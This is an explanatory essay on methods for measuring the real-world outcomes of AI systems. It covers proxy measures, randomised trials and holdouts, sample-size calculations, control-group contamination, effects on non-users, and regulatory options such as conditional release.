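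Sorting changes into narrower groups leaves fewer in each, and the method needs many changes per group. The largest online platforms run more than 10,000 experiments a year, so they could collect a few hundred similar changes quickly, but a hospital or a small company could not. An AI developer that wanted to judge entire new models would need 40 years to collect 200 of them at five major releases a year. Those models would also differ so much that evaluators could learn little about the latest from the early ones. The method is therefore best suited to frequent, modest changes to a product with many users.

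Long experiments are rare even on large platforms, and companies don't choose at random which experiments to run for a long time. Teams usually stop an experiment early if a change is obviously bad, so the records contain little evidence about how the effects of harmful changes develop over time.

### When the online measure is itself a proxy

A test that predicts an online measure is only as useful as that measure. Meta's method predicts engagement, but people may return to an assistant either because it helped them or because it didn't solve their problem the first time.

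*When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) shows how an online experiment can favour the worse of two models. A company gives each model to 100 people who want help with a routine email, and counts how often the draft is usable. Each model succeeds with 90 people. The better model writes an excellent email for 80 of them, who then trust it with a difficult request, while the weaker model does so for only 10. The better model succeeds on 70 percent of difficult requests and the weaker one on 30 percent, and both succeed on 90 percent of routine ones. When the 90 people each model helped return for a second round, the better model succeeds on only 72 percent of requests, because most of them are difficult, while the weaker model succeeds on 83 percent.

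An offline test that gave both models the same requests would have ranked them correctly. So when an evaluation and an experiment disagree, the experiment can be the one that's wrong. Reporting success separately for routine and difficult requests would resolve the disagreement in this case.

Short experiments can also mislead about the long run, though participants in the industry workshop thought complete reversals were rare. At Netflix, decisions based on two weeks of data would have matched decisions based on two months in 95 percent of 200 experiments. The exceptions tend to involve the quality of what people see. Facebook once removed some of its quality rules, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than the others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. A company that had validated its offline test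 against the first month's activity would have chosen the change that eventually made users less active.

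## How could evaluators measure the outcomes of frontier systems directly?

Checking whether an early or easy-to-collect measure predicts an outcome requires measuring the outcome itself. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that online platforms need long experiments both to find good early measures and to check the ones they already use. Outcomes are harder to measure for frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose AI models, than for a customer-support agent because people use frontier systems for almost anything.

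### Choosing an outcome

A support agent exists to solve customers' problems, but a general-purpose model may help one person with a tax return, another with a divorce and a third with chest pain. No single number can measure the outcomes of all three, so evaluators have to pick particular uses. It makes sense to start with uses that are very common or in which mistakes do serious damage.

Even within one use of an AI system, people want different things. Mondal and Bhardwaj imagine a company considering an AI coding assistant for 5,000 engineers. Senior engineers may want to work faster, junior engineers need to learn, and security engineers want code that attackers can't exploit. In their invented results, the assistant scores +0.4 for senior engineers, −0.3 for junior engineers and −0.5 for security review. The average could still be positive if most of the engineers were senior.

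*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) suggests that evaluators first agree on a "theory of change" with the people affected, writing down the problem, the improvement they want and what would probably happen otherwise. Writing this down makes the choice of outcome easier to challenge, though it doesn't settle what to do when the groups disagree.

Most measured outcomes are also proxies for later ones. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered 5,960 American adults a chat with AI on the Google Health App before a medical appointment. People who used an agent designed for the task felt better prepared and more confident about what to ask than those who used a minimally instructed chatbot. But they answered the survey right after the chat, so it couldn't show whether the appointment went better or whether their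 health improved.

Evaluators who stop measuring too early can overestimate how useful a system is. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, asked 2,302 people in the UK to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, but their wellbeing was no better than the control group's.

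An outcome can also be too remote. One conversation about a career is unlikely to change someone's general wellbeing within three weeks, even if the advice was excellent. Evaluators can reasonably measure an earlier outcome when good evidence already links it to the later one. For example, a trial of an AI system that helps people take their blood pressure tablets could measure blood pressure, a well-validated surrogate for stroke. No comparable evidence links feeling prepared for an appointment to later outcomes.

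### Measuring what people can do

In May 2026, Mondal and Bhardwaj proposed a general method based on what people are able to do. Evaluators would measure several abilities, such as speed, decision quality and unaided skill, and calculate the change in each one, U₁, U₂ and so on. They could then combine the changes into one score:

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + …

The weights w reflect how much each ability matters to the person. Suppose a coding assistant raises a junior engineer's speed by 4 points and lowers her unaided skill by 3. If speed has a weight of 0.7 and skill 0.3, the score is +1.9. If the weights are swapped, the score is −0.9. Mondal and Bhardwaj prefer to report the separate changes, because a single score can hide a loss.

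Their method has four stages:

1. List the people affected and what each group is trying to achieve.
2. Decide which abilities matter to each group and how to measure them.
3. Predict how the system might change those abilities over time. For instance, it might leave junior engineers with too little practice.
4. Compare people working alone, the AI working alone and people working with the AI. Follow them over time, report each group separately and check whether the predicted changes occurred.

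The third stage is easy to skip, but it determines whom evaluators should follow and for how long. If they expect junior engineers to lose skill over six months, a two-week trial of senior engineers can't test that prediction.

To reduce the cost, Mondal and Bhardwaj suggest predicting long-term effects with simulated people, calibrated against data from real use. In the coding example, which is hypothetical, a simulation takes days instead of a year to predict a 23 percent loss of unaided skill. Mondal and Bhardwaj acknowledge that simulated users may share the blind spots of the AI being tested. In Bean's trial of medical chatbots, simulated patients were a poor guide to real ones.

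Mondal and Bhardwaj have not yet shown that their method leads to better decisions, because they haven't carried out a full evaluation with it. The method also suits some uses better than others. For example, a customer who receives her refund is better off even if she can't do anything new. Counting refunds is simpler than stretching the meaning of "ability" to cover this case.

### Testing a benchmark's assumptions

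Evaluators may be able to find some problems without running a trial. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez et al., 2026) distinguishes two kinds of assumption behind a medical benchmark. *Task assumptions* are about whether the benchmark's conversations resemble real ones, which researchers can check by collecting some real conversations. *Outcome assumptions* are about what happens afterwards, such as whether patients follow the advice, which researchers can check only with data on people's behaviour.

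They used Bean's trial to estimate how much each kind matters. The models named a relevant condition 95 percent of the time when given doctors' full descriptions, 83 percent when given single messages written by patients, and 64 percent when given full conversations. The people using the models named one only 34 percent of the time. A more realistic benchmark could therefore have revealed 31 points of the 61-point drop, but the other 30 appeared only when people gave their own answers.

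Raman and colleagues propose that every benchmark come with a "BenchmarkCard". The benchmark's designers would record who wrote the questions, whether the questions contain all the necessary information and whether the model's answer counts as the final decision. A hospital would compare the card with its own plans, then test the model on a sample of real patients' messages and fix what it could. It would then rank the remaining assumptions by importance and look for existing evidence on each. Only the important assumptions without good evidence would need a behavioural study or a trial.

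This is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, but Raman and colleagues haven't tested whether the cards improve anyone's decisions. Their estimate of the two gaps comes from a single trial, and it explains why performance fell from 95 to 34 percent but doesn't measure the benefit. People without a chatbot got about 47 percent right, so even a benchmark that predicted the 34 percent exactly would not have shown that the chatbots were no help.

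### Study designs

The simplest trial gives some people access to a system and others none. The UK AI Security Institute used this design in a 500-person pilot to measure how much a language model helps with common work tasks. The result of such a trial applies only to the people, tasks and system involved. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that a successful trial of AI-assisted diagnosis is evidence for the particular combination of model, doctors and working routine tested.

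What the control group does matters just as much. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, the control group also talked to a chatbot, but about hobbies. The trial therefore showed that discussing a problem with AI was no better than discussing a hobby with it, but did not test whether either was better than not using AI.

Sometimes researchers need to randomise groups instead of individuals. If a doctor uses AI with every second patient, what she learns from it may change how she treats the others. Assigning whole clinics avoids this, but it requires more patients, because patients at the same clinic tend to have similar results.

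A company that plans to give a system to everyone can still learn from a *staggered release*, in which people get access in random order. Nuffield Foundation's *AI, performance, and wellbeing* describes a trial of this kind with 38,000 office employees in 96 countries. Over 18 months, the researchers will compare the pay, promotions, departures and wellbeing of employees who have an AI coaching tool with those of employees still waiting for it. Staff may accept a delay more readily than a permanent refusal. But the comparison ends when the last group gets the tool, so if nobody waits longer than a year, the trial can't show the effects of two years of use.

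A *long-term holdout* keeps a small random group on the old version after everyone else has switched to the new one. This can show whether effects grow or fade over time. Pinterest found that a feature using notification badges raised the number of daily users by 7 percent at first, but only 2.5 percent in the long run. When the music service Pandora changed the number of adverts, some effects were more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

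Evaluators can also test people after taking the system away. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised experiments on maths and reading with 1,222 people. AI improved performance at first, but performance dropped sharply once people had to work alone. The researchers warn that such effects could accumulate with regular use, which only a longer study could show.

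Finally, researchers can link people's use of AI to official records. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, and linked their answers to monthly records of pay and hours. They compared changes in earnings between workers who used chatbots and similar workers who didn't. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, the average difference was close to zero, and the data ruled out effects larger than 2 percent.

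Questionnaires alone would have made the results look better. In workplaces that encouraged chatbots and provided both tools and training, 19 percent of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. The two findings are compatible, since most users said they spent the saved time on other work. Employers may have gained from that, but the company accounts available to the researchers ended in 2022.

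Researchers can follow records cheaply for years without relying on people's memories, but linking records doesn't make a study randomised. Workers chose whether to use chatbots, and those who did might have had faster or slower pay growth anyway. A stronger study would combine the two approaches by assigning access at random and asking participants for permission to follow them through official records.

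### How many people would a trial need?

Serious failures are often rare, so a trial needs many people to detect a change in them. In the Kenyan clinics, treatment failed for about 2 percent of patients in the control group. Suppose a better AI system would cut that to 1.5 percent, and researchers want 80 percent *power*, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The number of patients they need in each group is

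n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, and 0.84 to 80 percent power. This gives

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) / 0.000025

or about 10,800 patients per group. That is more than twice as many as the Kenyan trial had. The number depends heavily on the size of the improvement and on how common failure is:

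| Failure rate without AI | Failure rate with AI | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 2,300 |
| 2% | 1.5% | 10,800 |
| 2% | 1.75% | 46,200 |
| 10% | 7.5% | 2,000 |

The second and fourth rows both show a reduction of a quarter, but the trial in the fourth row needs less than a fifth as many patients because failure is more common. Researchers can therefore run much smaller trials by studying people at high risk, as long as they don't assume the result applies to everyone else.

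These figures treat every patient as independent. If each clinician treats m patients, researchers must multiply the number by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between clinicians. With 90 patients per clinician and a ρ of just 0.01, the multiplier is 1.89. The trial would then need about 20,400 patients and 227 clinicians per group, whereas the Kenyan trial had about 50 clinicians per group.

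A trial of 21,600 people would be huge for a chain of clinics but tiny for a popular chatbot. Luettgau and colleagues cite an estimate of 800 million users for GPT-4o, so the trial would include fewer than three in every 100,000 of them. For a company of that size, the main expense would be finding out what happened to people after they closed the app.

### Models change faster than trials

A model may be out of date by the time its trial results are published. Luettgau and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o from May 2024 and published their results in November 2025. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (2026), which evaluates software that matches patients to clinical trials, warns that hospitals should treat any substantial change to the model or its instructions as a new version and check it again before use.

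Researchers may be able to test a new version of a system by reusing part of an old version's trial. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do this for software that flags high-risk patients. If both versions would flag a patient, that patient should get the same care under either, so the old result also counts as evidence about the new version. Researchers then recruit mainly patients whom only the new version flags. In simulated breast cancer screening trials, this cut the number of new participants by 46.6 percent and saved more than $2.8 million.

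The saving depends on how similar the versions are. When Nercessian and colleagues compared the new breast cancer model with a less similar one, only 2.5 percent of the patients in the new model's high-risk group were also in the other model's high-risk group. The method also requires similar patients, the same definition of the outcome and the same care after a warning. It might work for a chatbot that sorts patients into a few fixed categories, but it would be hard to apply to open-ended advice because two chatbots rarely write the same reply.

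Evaluators could also test a class of systems. A hospital could randomly assign some wards to use the best current model, replacing it as better ones appear. This would answer whether the hospital should adopt such tools at all. Online platforms already run experiments in which the product changes during the experiment. Sigerson and colleagues note that the result then describes the whole sequence of versions, and that it is hard to say what effect the final version would have had by itself.

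A rolling trial would partly solve that. The hospital would keep a control group and measure outcomes throughout, but assign new patients to each new version in turn. Researchers would compare each version with the control patients from the same period, so that a bad flu season wouldn't make a version look worse. Each version would still need enough patients, but the hospital would only have to set up the trial once.

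### When the control group uses AI anyway

Many people will no longer work without AI. In METR's second trial with programmers, one participant completed none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, as well as tasks that participants don't choose. It could also assign each programmer to use AI on all tasks or none, which would stop people from withholding particular tasks but might discourage more of them from joining.

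Alternatively, researchers can randomly *encourage* some people to use AI, for example with training and a free licence, and leave the rest alone. But AI use may not differ much between the two groups, which would weaken the comparison. In Denmark, about 40 percent of workers had used chatbots at work even where employers did nothing to promote them, and the share was nearly twice as high where employers encouraged their use.

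Suppose 80 percent of patients in the encouraged group and 40 percent in the control group get AI-assisted care, which cuts the rate of treatment failure from 2 to 1.5 percent. The overall failure rate would be 1.6 percent in the encouraged group and 1.8 percent in the control group. Detecting that difference would take about 66,000 patients per group, roughly six times as many as a trial would need if everyone followed their assignment.

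A company deciding whether to release a new model needs to know if people will do better with it than with the tools they already have, including rival chatbots, so a control group that uses other AI is the right comparison. A government that wants to know what AI as a whole has done for people would need a different comparison.

### Effects on everyone else

A system can help its users at other people's expense. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied a tool that writes cover letters for workers on Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short jobs. Using it raised a worker's chance of hearing back from an employer by an estimated 3.56 percentage points, from an average of about 7 percent. This evidence is fairly weak because the effect was significant only at the 10 percent level and faded after two months.

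Meanwhile, cover letters became less informative. The correlation between how well a letter matched the job and whether the employer replied fell by 51 percent, and employers gave more weight to workers' past reviews. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 jobs and half of the applicants get an AI writing tool. If the users win 60 jobs and the others 40, researchers running an ordinary trial would conclude that the tool raises the chance of success by half, from 8 to 12 percent, even though there are still only 100 jobs. They could avoid this mistake by giving the tool to everyone in some randomly chosen job markets and to no one in others, then comparing total hiring and the quality of the work. Finding enough separate markets is difficult.

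### Harms that appear late

Some harms may take months or years to develop. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lists loneliness, emotional dependence, loss of skills and worsening mental illness among the risks of prolonged chatbot use. The randomised trials it describes lasted three to 12 weeks. Participants in longer trials tend to drop out, and people who know that researchers are reading their conversations may not use a chatbot as they normally would.

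Following people over time without a control group can mislead too. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Some chatbots personalised their answers and others didn't. Changes in how close people felt to the chatbot, and how useful they found it, came mostly from repeated use. If everyone had used a personalised version, the researchers could easily have attributed those changes to personalisation.

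Short and long experiments on online platforms usually give similar results, but this is only partly reassuring because the experiments mostly measured how much people used a website. People could keep using a chatbot just as much while their own skills declined.

Researchers could report early results on time, keep a small holdout group and continue to check for a few harms they named in advance. That way, they wouldn't have to postpone every decision until they know the long-term effects.

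### Who has the data?

Companies know who used which version of a model and what they asked it, but usually not whether those people later lost a job or recovered from an illness. Health services and tax authorities record such outcomes, but they usually don't know who used a model. Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers directly about their chatbot use, through invitations that Statistics Denmark sent to the workers' official digital mailboxes. Unlike any single company's records, the survey covered every brand of chatbot, but people's reports of their own use are less precise than logs.

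The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) acknowledges that existing evidence doesn't clearly answer many of the most important policy questions. The government has set up a unit whose work includes improving researchers' access to data. Mondal and Bhardwaj propose a shared repository in which anyone could see how an AI system was used, but only approved researchers could see the outcomes. Raman and colleagues want a public database of language model trials, like the registries for clinical trials. If companies had to register trials before starting them, outsiders could also see which trials had no reported results.

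### Releasing a system before the proof is in

Regulators could let a company release an AI system on condition that it runs a trial to confirm the benefit, much as the FDA does with accelerated approval. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act relies on benchmarks in several places, according to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025). The researchers expect benchmarks to help show that high-risk systems are accurate, robust and secure, and to help identify general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. A company could meet those requirements without knowing whether its users were better off.

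The history of cancer drugs suggests three conditions for such a scheme. The trial should be under way before release, because confirmatory trials that started late left patients uncertain for years. The regulator should specify in advance which outcome the trial will measure, so that a company can't confirm one proxy with another. And permission should expire on a set date unless the company has reported its results.

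To measure an AI system's outcomes, the company would also have to choose a control group on the day of release, either by giving people access in stages, in random order, or by keeping a holdout group without access. A popular AI system can reach almost everyone within months, which leaves no control group. After a new cancer drug comes out, by contrast, many patients are still on older treatments and can serve as a comparison.

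Such a rule would work best for products sold with a specific claim, such as a chatbot for deciding who needs urgent care. It would be hard to apply to a general-purpose model, since no trial could cover all its uses. For these models, a regulator could instead require trials for a few high-risk uses and leave the rest to benchmarks and monitoring. Mondal and Bhardwaj accept that benchmarks are valuable for low-stakes uses and for quick development.

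Even in medicine, such trials are rare. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined 8,532 registered studies of medical AI and found that hardly any were testing generative systems, such as chatbots, before wider use.

### The cost of waiting

The strongest reason not to require trials before release is that people would have to wait for systems that work. Suppose an AI system cuts treatment failure from 2 to 1.5 percent among a million patients a year. Delaying it by a year would lead to 5,000 avoidable failures. Releasing it immediately to everyone except a control group of 10,800 would lead to 54 such failures.

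But the same arithmetic applies to a system that does harm. If it raised the failure rate from 2 to 2.5 percent, releasing it at once would cause almost 5,000 extra failures in a year, while testing it first on 10,800 patients would cause 54. So early release makes more sense when there is already good reason to expect a benefit, and when the company can withdraw the system quickly if the trial goes badly.

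Trials also cost money, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones, so a strict rule could leave fewer companies in the market. Mondal and Bhardwaj reply that the harm from untested systems can far exceed the cost of evaluating them. That is plausible for the failures they collected, but a fair calculation would also count the useful systems that a rule would delay or prevent.

How long a trial delays a system's release depends on how soon its outcome can be measured. The Kenyan researchers could count treatment failures 14 days after a visit. If a trial like theirs took ten weeks, waiting for it would cause about 1,000 avoidable failures in the example above, instead of 5,000. Waiting would do far more harm for a system whose benefits take five years to appear, such as one that helps prevent heart disease, so the case for releasing it with a control group already in place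 is much stronger.
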